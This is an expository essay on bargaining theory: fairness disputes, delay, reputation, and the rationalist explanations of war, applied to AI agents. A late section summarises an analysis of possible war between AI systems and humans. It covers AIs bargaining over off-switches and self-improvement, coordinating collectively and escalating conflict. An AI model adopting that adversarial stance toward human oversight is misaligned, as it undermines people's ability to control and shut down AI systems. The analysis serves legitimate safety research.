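Deliberation might help agents reconcile their principles. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents debated how to allocate scarce resources among eight patients. An agent following a Rawlsian framework, which favours the worst-off person, moved an agent without that framework towards fairer proposals. Debate failed under a prioritarian framework, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. But these agents were dividing resources among other people, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that would lose by conceding.

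Developers could also build a division rule into an agent, though this would help only if the other side used the same rule. Singh and colleagues guide a model's proposed divisions towards the Nash solution, and report 99% Nash efficiency on synthetic problems, 89% on one set of human negotiations and 54% on another.

### Making unfair claims unprofitable

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to deal with agents that have other ideas of fairness. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents, A and B, that can read each other's code. Steady cooperation gives each 12, and steady defection gives each 8. B offers a deal in which it defects once while A always cooperates, which would give A 9 and B 14. A should refuse, even though 9 is more than it would get from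 steady defection, because other agents that could predict its acceptance would offer it nothing better.

But B may sincerely believe that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair, and a flat refusal would then leave both with 8. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, A may accept an unfair deal only if B also gets less than it would from the deal A considers fair. A could accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, which gives both more than 8 but gives B less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to A's terms. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the proposal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

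In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the idea to an ultimatum game with 10 to divide. If the responder thinks 5 each is fair and the proposer claims an amount c greater than 5, the responder accepts with probability (5/c)^1.01. This is slightly less than 5/c, so the proposer's expected payoff is slightly less than 5.

| Proposer claims | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss |
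|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

A proposer who knows this policy has no reason to claim 6 as a bluff. One who sincerely considers 6 fair may claim it anyway, and the two agents then lose about 17% of the surplus on average. The responder bears much of this loss, since accepting would have given it 4. The policy still does far better than rejecting every offer below 5, which would leave both agents with nothing even if they disagreed by a single cent.

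People reject low offers more harshly than this. In data that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted an offer of 4 out of 10 in 79% of cases and an offer of 3 in 45%, so proposers earned 4.74 on average by claiming 6 and only 3.15 by claiming 7. Harsher rejection can make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders would accept an offer of 3 with probability 70%, but a few soft ones would accept it with probability 90%. The proposer would then earn an average of 4.90 from most responders and 6.30 from the soft ones. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, the proposer earns more on average by offering 3 to everyone than by splitting evenly.

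The policy also has to be credible, since a responder would prefer to accept 4 once it is offered. Yudkowsky is considering agents that can predict each other's decision procedures, so an agent's willingness to reject affects which offers it receives.

The losses are much larger when the principles are far apart. Suppose A considers X fair in the X-or-Y game and B considers Y fair. If A proposes X, which would give A twice what B considers fair, B accepts just under half the time. A then expects about 2 and B about 0.5. If B proposes Y, A accepts just under half the time, and each expects about 1. With the fair coin, A would expect 3 and B 1.5.

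In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for it. In this game A would get 2 and B would get 1, the most that Stastny and colleagues' argument allows. A and B could achieve this with a lottery that gives equal chances to X, Y and no deal, so a third of the surplus is still lost. A commenter pointed out that neither player gains by treating the other well, so a slightly spiteful agent could cut the other's share without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's small penalty prevents this. Armstrong had earlier proved that any bargaining solution that gives agents no reason to lie about their preferences must sometimes be inefficient.

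### Whether intelligent agents would agree on a rule

One objection is that advanced agents would work out the right rule for themselves, as they would the right answer in mathematics. The Nash rule would be the leading candidate because it follows from simple axioms, agents in Young's model reach it through learning and mistakes, and, as Singh and colleagues note, players who take turns making offers approach it as they become more patient. Yudkowsky's scheme also gives agents an incentive to converge. An agent that thinks it deserves more than others think it does will lose deals, and one that thinks it deserves less will give gains away, so each does best by matching what others expect.

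This incentive rewards agreement on any rule. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the most plausible solutions to bargaining problems have probably already been discovered, but the axioms they share don't single one out, and adding one more can lead to either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, depending on the axiom. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes a fifth rule, under which both players fall equally far short of their best payoffs. In the X-or-Y game, it gives A 3.33 and B 1.33. Greater intelligence helps an agent see what each axiom implies, but two agents who understand this perfectly could still prefer different axioms, especially since each can calculate which rule gives it more.

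Two agents who agree on a rule could still disagree about its inputs. Under the Nash rule, for example, they could dispute whether A's device counts as part of the disagreement point, or what B's payoffs are. Any neutral-looking test for settling these questions may favour one side and become a new subject of dispute.

Current systems give little reason to expect convergence soon. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers have become alike in competitive play but not in cooperation. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models learn fairness in bargaining from their initial training on text, and that further training to maximise reward can destroy it. Models that share a habit of fairness could therefore lose it when companies train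 them to win negotiations. Far more capable agents might still converge, since they would have stronger reasons to look for common ground.

Agents might not need to agree completely on what is fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, smaller disagreements cause smaller losses, so a responder who considers 5 fair and a proposer who claims 5.1 lose about 2% of the surplus. Agents could also adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements to make a failed bargain less harmful without first settling who is right about fairness.

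## Why bargaining over shares can stall

Agents that disagree about fairness can still try to divide a surplus by bargaining. In the standard model, two fully informed players settle on the first offer. Models that explain delay drop one or more of the standard model's assumptions. In several of these models, players waste much of the surplus, although both would gain by settling at once.

### Alternating offers

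In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players, A and B, divide a surplus of 1. A proposes a division, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, B makes the next proposal one round later, and they keep taking turns until one accepts. Delay reduces the value of a share, because a share x in the next round is worth only δx now.

Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game if each player always insists on its share, but most of these equilibria rest on empty threats. Suppose both players insist on 0.5, and δ is 0.9. If A offers 0.46, B's strategy is to refuse. But refusing would get B 0.5 a round later, worth 0.45 now, so B does better by accepting.

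To find a division that survives this test, let x be the proposer's share. If B rejects A's offer, B becomes the proposer and gets x in the next round, worth δx now. A therefore offers B exactly δx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, A gets 0.526 and B gets 0.474. The first mover's advantage shrinks as the players become more patient, and both shares approach one half.

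*Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a short proof that no other division is possible. Let M and m be the highest and lowest shares that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. B accepts any offer above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. B refuses any offer below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Combining the two inequalities gives m ≥ 1/(1 + δ) and M ≤ 1/(1 + δ), so M and m are equal.

If the players' discount factors differ, the first mover gets

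(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 0.2/0.28, or 71%, of the surplus. If the discount factors are swapped, A gets only 36%, despite moving first. The less patient player accepts less because delay reduces its payoff more. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount for each round of delay. If the first mover loses less per round, it gets the entire surplus, even if the difference is tiny.

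### What immediate agreement depends on

The division depends on the order of offers. If A goes first and makes two offers for every one of B's, A's share is (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³), which approaches two thirds as the players become very patient. Two AI agents that can send messages whenever they like have no fixed order of offers, so they would first have to agree on one, and each would prefer an order that favours itself.

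The players must also know each other's patience and what each gains from a deal. If B's patience is private information, B may reject a reasonable offer to seem more patient than it is.

Rubinstein's players only bargain, while agents like A and B would also be choosing whether to cooperate or defect as they bargain. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds a game with such choices to each round without agreement, and shows that there can then be several subgame-perfect equilibria. In some models of this type, even fully informed players can take a long time to agree, because they can reward or punish each other by how they act during negotiations.

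A third player can bring back every division. Suppose A, B and C must all agree, and whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one. Ray describes a construction by Maria Herrero and Avner Shaked in which A demands the whole surplus and the others accept. It works as follows:

1. If B rejects A's demand, B has to make a proposal. Whatever B proposes, at least one of A and C gets no more than half.
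2. That player rejects the proposal and claims the whole surplus in the next round, which is worth δ now. This is better than half if δ is above 1/2.
3. B therefore gets nothing by rejecting A's demand, and has no reason to do so.

The same threats can support an equal division or one that wastes part of the surplus, since any player who proposes something else ends up with nothing. These threats fail with only two players, because the proposer can offer the single responder nearly everything, and the responder would accept that rather than wait a round for slightly more.

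Assuming that players ignore the history of the talks restores a single prediction. At δ = 0.9, the proposer then gets 36% and the other two get 32% each. But real agents may well remember who rejected what. Ambrus and Lu (2010), in *A continuous-time model of multilateral bargaining*, obtain a unique result without that assumption by adding a deadline and letting players make offers at random times. If the deadline is distant and players discount little, each gets a share proportional to how often it can make offers.

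### Holding out

A simple model of delay is the war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to give in. Suppose A and B each demand 0.6 of a surplus of 1, and a player who concedes gets the remaining 0.4. Time is continuous, and both players discount payoffs at a rate r of 0.1 per period, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.90.

In the symmetric equilibrium, neither player knows when the other will concede. Let λ be the rate at which each concedes, so that the chance of a concession in a very short time dt is λdt. If A waits that long, it gains 0.2 with probability λdt, because it gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. Waiting also delays the 0.4 that A could have now, which costs 0.1 × 0.4 × dt. A is willing to choose at random only if these are equal:

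0.2λ = 0.04, so λ = 0.2.

Since either player can end the standoff, it ends at a rate of 0.4 per period and lasts 2.5 periods on average. A is indifferent between waiting and conceding at the start for 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4, and the same is true of B. Together they expect 0.8, so they expect to lose a fifth of the surplus.

More generally, if both players demand a share a, each concedes at a rate of r(1 − a)/(2a − 1) and has an expected payoff of 1 − a. Together they lose an expected 2a − 1 of the surplus, which is the amount by which their demands exceed it. If both demand 0.8, the expected loss is three fifths of the surplus.

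| Each player's demand | Discount rate r | Average delay in periods | Share of surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 25 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 15 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 150 | 60% |

A more patient player loses less from each period of waiting but waits longer, and the two effects cancel out. For the same reason, AI agents would not avoid the loss merely by exchanging messages faster. The standoff ends because the agents lose by going without the surplus, not because they have made a certain number of offers.

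The war of attrition has other equilibria. If A expects B never to concede, A should concede immediately, and B gets 0.6. The roles can also be reversed. These outcomes waste nothing, but the players need some way of knowing who is supposed to concede, and the same kind of problem kept them from agreeing on shares.

### The value of seeming stubborn

In this war of attrition, neither player can suggest 0.5 each. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) explains why players might hold out even when they are free to compromise. The paper assumes a small chance that each player is stubborn, meaning that it always makes the same demand and never accepts less.

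A flexible B can then gain by imitating a stubborn one. If A offers a compromise, it reveals that it is flexible, while B might still be stubborn, so B has good reason to wait and A has good reason to give in soon. Abreu and Gul prove that if both players can make offers frequently, a player who reveals flexibility concedes almost immediately. This holds whatever the exact order of offers, so the order matters much less than in Rubinstein's model.

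The possibility of stubbornness also determines which player has to give way. As B holds out, A becomes more confident that B is stubborn, since a flexible B would probably have conceded by then. If B is stubborn with initial probability z, and concedes at an overall rate λ averaged across flexible and stubborn types, A becomes certain after −ln(z)/λ periods. In equilibrium, both players must become certain at the same time. Otherwise the player who became certain first would concede at once if flexible, and the other would stop conceding shortly before then to wait for that concession. The player who would take longer to convince its partner therefore has to concede with some probability at the start.

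Small differences in reputation can then have a large effect on the outcome. Suppose both players demand 0.6 and r is 0.1. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither concedes at the start, and any flexible player concedes within 23 periods. If B's chance is 5% instead, B needs only 15 periods to convince A that it is stubborn, while A still needs 23. A makes up the difference by conceding immediately with a probability of 80%. This raises a flexible B's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.56, while a flexible A still expects 0.4.

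Demanding a larger share weakens a player's bargaining position. If A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.8, A loses little by waiting for B, because conceding would give it only 0.2. B would get 0.4 by conceding, so it loses more by waiting. To keep each other indifferent between waiting and conceding, A has to concede at a rate of 0.1 and B at only 0.05, so B takes twice as long to convince A that it is stubborn. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, B concedes at once with 90% probability. If that chance is one in 10,000, the probability rises to 99%.

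When players can imitate stubborn types with many different demands, a tiny chance of stubbornness leads to a specific division with almost no delay. Abreu and Gul show that the shares are then inversely proportional to the players' discount rates. Equally patient players get half each, and if player B discounts the future at twice player A's rate, A gets two thirds. Rubinstein's model gives the same shares when offers are very frequent.

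Delay returns when stubbornness is more than a remote possibility, and two stubborn players with incompatible demands never agree. Developers could create this problem by training agents to insist on a fixed share. (An agent that could prove its stubbornness would not need to wait for others to infer it, but other agents might then race to commit themselves first.)

Some experimental evidence supports the reputational account. In Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), participants bargained in a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model that included obstinate types, and they imitated those types, as the theory predicts.

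### Reputation in a repeated game

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) applies the idea to players who interact while they bargain. In each round, the players choose actions in a stage game and can offer a binding contract that would govern all later play. A folk theorem allows a wide range of efficient divisions when there are no stubborn types, but if each player has a small chance of being one of many stubborn types, every equilibrium gives the players close to the shares in Nash's theory of bargaining with threats.

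A player can secure nearly this share by demanding it in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its best threat while it waits. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each would defect while demanding 3, and the predicted outcome would be steady cooperation rather than an arrangement that gives A 4 and B 1.5.

This prediction depends on binding contracts. Without one, A and B return to the ordinary repeated game once both have revealed that they are flexible, and almost any division could result. Abreu and Pearce also assume that a stubborn player announces at the start which kind of stubborn player it is.

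Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, drops that announcement and finds that almost every efficient division can again occur in equilibrium. He uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Most stubborn players are now secretly soft, meaning they act tough at first but may give in later, so anyone who meets a seemingly tough player has reason to wait and see whether it is soft.

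Suppose one in ten stubborn players is really tough. In Wolitzky's equilibrium, a flexible partner waits until a payoff of 1 is worth only 0.1 in present terms, which takes 23 periods when r is 0.1. Pretending to be tough thus earns a player only about 0.1, so the player prefers any larger share. The equilibria can give one player anything between 0.1 and 1.9 of a total of 2. Predicting the shares therefore requires knowing which kinds of stubbornness the players consider likely, as well as that there is a small chance of stubbornness. Two AI agents from different developers could have quite different expectations about which kinds are likely.

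### Longer futures and harder bargaining

Fearon argues that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. He bases this on a model that starts with a war of attrition, in which two states choose between two versions of a treaty, each favouring a different state. Both are worse off without cooperation until one concedes, and they then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen treaty.

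A lower discount rate makes the better treaty more valuable and makes conceding today less attractive relative to conceding tomorrow. If neither treaty is enforceable, the parties have no reason to bargain seriously, and if only one is, they have nothing to bargain over. Standoffs arise when the parties value the future enough to make both treaties enforceable.

Fearon gives an example in which the better treaty is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, relative to no agreement. If the discount rate is 10% a year, the states in the least efficient equilibrium take a year on average to agree, and they settle within the first year 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay.

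In the game between A and B, greater patience likewise makes agreements enforceable but prolongs the delay in reaching them. Suppose A holds out for the schedule that gives it about 4 and B about 1.5, B holds out for the mirror image, and both defect in the meantime. When δ is below 0.84, neither schedule is enforceable, so neither is worth holding out for. Both are enforceable when δ is 0.9 or 0.99, and in the symmetric equilibrium the standoff lasts an average of about 20 rounds at 0.9 and about 240 at 0.99. At both values, A and B lose roughly 70% of what they would have gained by adopting either schedule at once.

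Fearon's second version adds private information. Each state knows its own cost of going without a treaty, c, but knows only that the other's cost is between 1 and 2. In equilibrium, a state holds out until time ln(c/(2(c − 1)))/r, where r is the discount rate. With r at 0.1, a state with a cost of 1.5 gives up after 4 periods, while one with a cost of 1.1 waits 17. Holding out therefore signals that a state's cost is low, but the state bears that cost while it waits. The first concession comes after about 3 periods on average. Fearon gives a figure of about 1/r, or 10 periods, but this is roughly when the state with the lower cost would have given up. Both figures grow as the discount rate falls.

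The limit to two treaties matters because states can usually propose something in between, and Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer when they can. Fully informed players normally agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. With private information, as players become more patient, delay disappears in some equilibria and grows without limit in others. Abreu and Gul's results make standoffs more plausible in this setting, since players who fear seeming weak may not offer a compromise.

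### Evidence from international negotiations

Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union seemed likely to disappear soon, so cooperation theory predicts that they would have agreed to limit the arms race if they could monitor compliance. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles expected the Soviets to give in first.

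Other explanations fit the case. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most US officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. The two sides also lacked a good way to monitor an agreement in the 1950s, because the Soviets refused inspections. Satellites largely solved this problem in the early 1960s. After that, the main obstacle to SALT I, the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, was a dispute over terms, such as which missiles should count towards the limits.

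Trade and territorial disputes fit the theory more loosely. Negotiators in several rounds of global trade talks spent more time on who would make concessions than on how to prevent cheating. Parties to a border dispute expect any settlement to last, and these disputes often continue for decades, as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. Governments usually agree faster on short-lived measures, such as a joint intervention to steady a currency.

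Fearon regards these comparisons as preliminary. He had no good way to measure governments' discount rates, and negotiations can drag on because of technical complexity or domestic politics. The comparisons also suffer from selection bias. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over treaties they couldn't enforce, so a sample of serious negotiations will make enforcement look less important than it is.

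However, when Drezner (2000) later examined why economic sanctions by groups of countries often fail, he found that the problem was enforcement, not bargaining. Private firms evaded the sanctions, and governments backed out of them. Fearon's mechanism is therefore a plausible source of delay, but the evidence does not show that it is usually the main one.

### Deadlines and the risk of discovery

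A known deadline changes when players concede. Suppose A and B again demand 0.6 each, and the surplus vanishes at a fixed date. If both concede at the last moment, a coin toss decides whose demand they adopt, so each expects 0.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player who has held out until then concedes with a probability of 80% and expects 0.48, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by conceding slightly earlier. With r at 0.1, nobody therefore concedes in the 1.8 periods before the last moment. If both players hold out until then, they have a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of losing everything. With demands of 0.8, the chance is 36%.

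The Kennedy Round of trade talks followed a similar pattern. According to Fearon, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. Self-imposed deadlines had little effect. Two rounds later, the United States and Europe let even congressional deadlines pass while they argued over farm subsidies.

Agents may instead risk losing the whole surplus at any time, for example because a competitor takes the opportunity or someone discovers a plan that the agents need to keep secret. Suppose this happens at a rate of μ. Each player then loses (r + μ) × 0.4 per period by waiting, instead of r × 0.4, so each concedes at a rate of 2(r + μ). With r and μ both at 0.1, the concession rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The standoff is shorter, but there is an 11% chance that the surplus is lost before either player concedes.

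The table shows the results when μ is 0.1.

| Each player's demand | Discount rate r | Average time until a deal or loss | Chance that the surplus is destroyed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 4.3 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 58% | 60% |

The expected loss is the same as without the risk, because each player can still secure 0.4 or 0.2 by conceding at once. But the risk changes the source of the loss. Impatient players lose partly through delay, while very patient players lose almost entirely through the chance of ending up with nothing.

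The size of the loss depends on whether the players know about the risk. If A and B demand 0.6 each and don't know about it, each still concedes at a rate of 0.2. With r and μ at 0.1, they then have a 20% chance of losing the surplus to discovery before they reach a deal, and the risk raises their expected loss from a fifth of the surplus to a third. If they know about the risk, they concede faster, and the chance of discovery before a deal is 11%. If each would also lose 0.4 that it already has, they concede faster still, and the chance falls to 8%.

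With more than two parties, a party that holds out also risks being excluded, because the others may reach a deal among themselves. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany repeatedly suggested that they might form their own free trade area. Fearon notes that this risk has much the same effect as impatience. The risk of exclusion puts pressure only on parties that the others can do without, so an agent whose consent is essential can still hold out.

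## When a dispute over shares becomes a fight

Parties that can't agree on shares may fight over them rather than just hold out. States sometimes go to war, and AI agents that controlled enough computers, money or weapons could also try to take by force what they didn't get by bargaining. This is puzzling because a fight destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, and they know that before they start.

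### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A then expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3. Both would do better under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this interval the bargaining range.

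The range is normally as wide as the combined cost of fighting, here 0.2, whichever side is stronger. So an expected gain from war does not by itself explain why a state fought. If A now holds only 0.3 of the prize, it would rather fight than leave things as they are. But B would rather hand over another 0.2, or even a little more, than fight.

The payoffs from fighting are the disagreement point, and the surplus is 0.2. The parties still have to choose a division within the range, so they can have a serious dispute over shares without any reason to fight.

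The argument holds only if the parties know that there is some true probability of victory, don't enjoy gambling with the prize, and can divide it finely. Fearon also measures the costs relative to what is at stake, so two parties that care enormously about the prize have small c_A and c_B, and therefore a narrow range, even if the fight would do a lot of damage.

### Private information and reasons to bluff

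The range can disappear if the parties disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A then insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which together exceed the prize. With these costs, the range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

Fearon doesn't think disagreement explains war by itself. Rational parties who disagree should realise that each knows something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a damaging fight by sharing it. Explaining war also requires a reason for them to keep quiet or lie. They have one when they bargain, because a party that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets better terms.

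The same problem arises if they agree on the odds but A doesn't know B's cost of fighting. Suppose A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. If A knew that B's cost was 0.1, it would demand 0.7 and B would accept. Now suppose B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with equal probability. A could safely demand 0.6, but it does better on average by demanding 0.65. B then fights if its cost is below 0.05, which has a probability of 25%. A expects 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.61, so it is rational for A to risk a fight that both sides would like to avoid.

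B could announce that a fight would do it little harm, but it would want to say this whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing. A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing, but only if a bluffer would be afraid to send it. Bluffers are often afraid to because the signal could start a war.

Fearon's examples include the crisis of July 1914, when Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected some bluster from Russia anyway. He also discusses the war of 1904. Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan beforehand because it was confident of winning, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

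Fearon is cautious about how much can be explained by secret information about military strength. If it were often important, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's tough bargaining that they are less likely to win than they thought, but he knows of no clear case. Errors of judgement may be a more common source of disagreements about who would win.

Making or accepting offers can also be risky. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers parties that can withdraw an offer after learning that the other side would accept it. Accepting then reveals that a party might settle for even less, so the parties may fight for a long time without making serious offers.

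### Shifting power

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains long wars poorly, since a few years of fighting usually show each side what the other can do. Private information also explains some short crises poorly. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted.

Powell's alternative is the commitment problem, in which a beneficial deal fails because a party would later gain by breaking it and can't commit to keeping it. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 in every round, and a fight settles who gets it from then on. Fighting now still gives A an average of 0.5 per round and B an average of 0.3. But everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in the next round and stay there.

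If B attacks now, it expects 0.3 per round. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this round. From the next round on, A could get 0.8 by fighting, so B can't expect more than 0.2. With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent division of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but A can't commit to accepting 0.6 once it is able to get 0.8.

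Greater patience makes a deal harder to reach. B is sure to attack only if δ is above 0.875. With δ at 0.8, the generous first round counts for more, so waiting could be worth as much as 0.36 to B and a deal is possible.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the amount a party can secure by fighting rises in a single round by more than the surplus from not fighting. Here, for very patient players, that amount rises by 0.3 and the surplus is 0.2, so bargaining breaks down. A slower shift may not cause a fight. If δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.9, and B makes the offers, then A will accept very small shares in the early rounds in exchange for larger ones later. B therefore does better by waiting than by fighting.

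In Fearon's version of the argument, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A may therefore have reason to limit its own growth or hand over some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably.

A surprise attack can create the same problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. A must then get at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B must get at least 0.45, so no division satisfies both. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this large. He thinks they mostly narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes other problems more dangerous. The advantages might be larger among software agents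 that could disable one another within seconds.

Sometimes the prize itself is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the improved position to demand more. Fearon found that rational parties could still avoid war over such stakes through a series of concessions, if each small concession changed the odds of victory only slightly. Powell adds that if a fight destroys a fraction d of the benefits, a sudden jump in those odds must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a fight. If d is 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. Two AI systems dividing computing power would be dividing a prize of this type, since whichever got more could use it to become stronger.

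Keeping the peace can also use up much of the gains. Suppose a division of 0.6 and 0.4 holds only if A and B each spend 0.15 per round on deterring the other. That leaves A with 0.45 and B with 0.25, so both would rather fight once and end the dispute. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

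### Prizes that cannot be divided

If the prize can't be split, A gets either 1 or 0, and it may be that neither outcome lies in the bargaining range. One side would then always prefer to fight. Fearon accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts that it matters much in practice. The party that gets the prize can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue, or the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have been settled by having two kings alternate, although domestic opinion would not have accepted it.

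Powell goes further and says that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. A lottery that awards the prize to A with probability 0.6 gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on average. Both prefer this to a war, which has the same odds but adds a cost. After the draw, however, the loser has nothing and could still expect to gain from a fight, 0.5 if the loser is A and 0.3 if it is B. The lottery therefore helps only if something makes the loser accept the result.

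Having multiple equilibria could also cause fighting. Powell reports in a footnote that Fearon suggested this explanation to him, but Powell finds it weak because a theory should explain why the parties end up in a violent equilibrium when both would be better off in a peaceful one. His objection is reasonable when the peaceful equilibrium is obvious, but weaker when there are several peaceful equilibria and each side insists on a different one, as in the laboratory games where people failed to match over a difference of ten cents.

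### War between AI systems and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the usual reasons for peace would be weaker between these systems and humans than they are between states.

One reason a dispute over shares between humans and AIs might become a fight is that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. Humans might also be overconfident, because many people doubt that AI systems could ever be independent agents. Bluffing would also work better than usual when both sides are so uncertain.

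Power could also shift very quickly. AI systems improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and they might eventually improve themselves. Goldstein points out that some of the most natural things to bargain over would also shift power. An AI system becomes stronger if humans let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. A compromise on either would still shift power, but by less.

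The remaining cause, missing focal points, affects how far a war escalates once it has begun. Schelling argued that states limit wars by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because each side can answer a violation in kind. AI systems might have no equivalent of our civilians, cities or territory. Goldstein models the choice as a stag hunt in which mutual restraint gives each side 0.4, mutual total war gives each 0.1, and a side that escalates alone gets 0.3 while the other gets 0. Restraint is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to show restraint too.

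This is a problem of equilibrium selection, not the commitment problem Goldstein calls it, because neither side would gain by breaking an agreement on restraint that it expected the other to keep. He also gives the wrong upper limit for the bargaining range, though his main arguments don't depend on it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, his formula allows only a share of 0.4 for A, while the true range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

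Some causes of conflict between AI systems and humans would also apply to conflict among AI systems. Power shifts probably apply most directly, because two systems could improve at different speeds and each could expect to fall behind. Systems might also find it hard to judge one another's strength, and they would have no earlier wars to learn from. But human overconfidence would not matter, and two AI systems might analyse evidence in more similar ways than an AI system and a human government would.

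The argument about missing focal points carries over least to conflicts between AI systems. Two AI systems could both depend on data centres, electricity and copies of themselves, so an attack on one side's data centre would have an obvious equivalent. They could use such similarities to limit a conflict, but only if both sides noticed the same ones.

Goldstein's model treats the AI systems as one of two sides. He suggests that they could coordinate through online votes, pooled funds and sanctions against systems that didn't comply. But systems with different goals would first have to agree on what each would get from coordinating. Goldstein also suggests that humans could make collective action by AI systems harder by building them with a wide range of architectures.

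### Why repetition can end at victory

Allies who defeat a common opponent have a new prize to divide, and the threats that held them together may no longer work. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, a defector facing grim trigger loses future payoffs worth 18 today if δ is 0.9. That loss wouldn't deter A from seizing a one-time prize if doing so gave A 20 more than its agreed share.

More patience helps if B can still punish A after a betrayal. With δ at 0.99, the loss is worth 198. But patience doesn't help if the betrayal would destroy B or leave it powerless. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However much they care about the future, tit-for-tat can't protect them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. The folk theorem assumes that the same players keep meeting, with the same ability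 to hurt each other.

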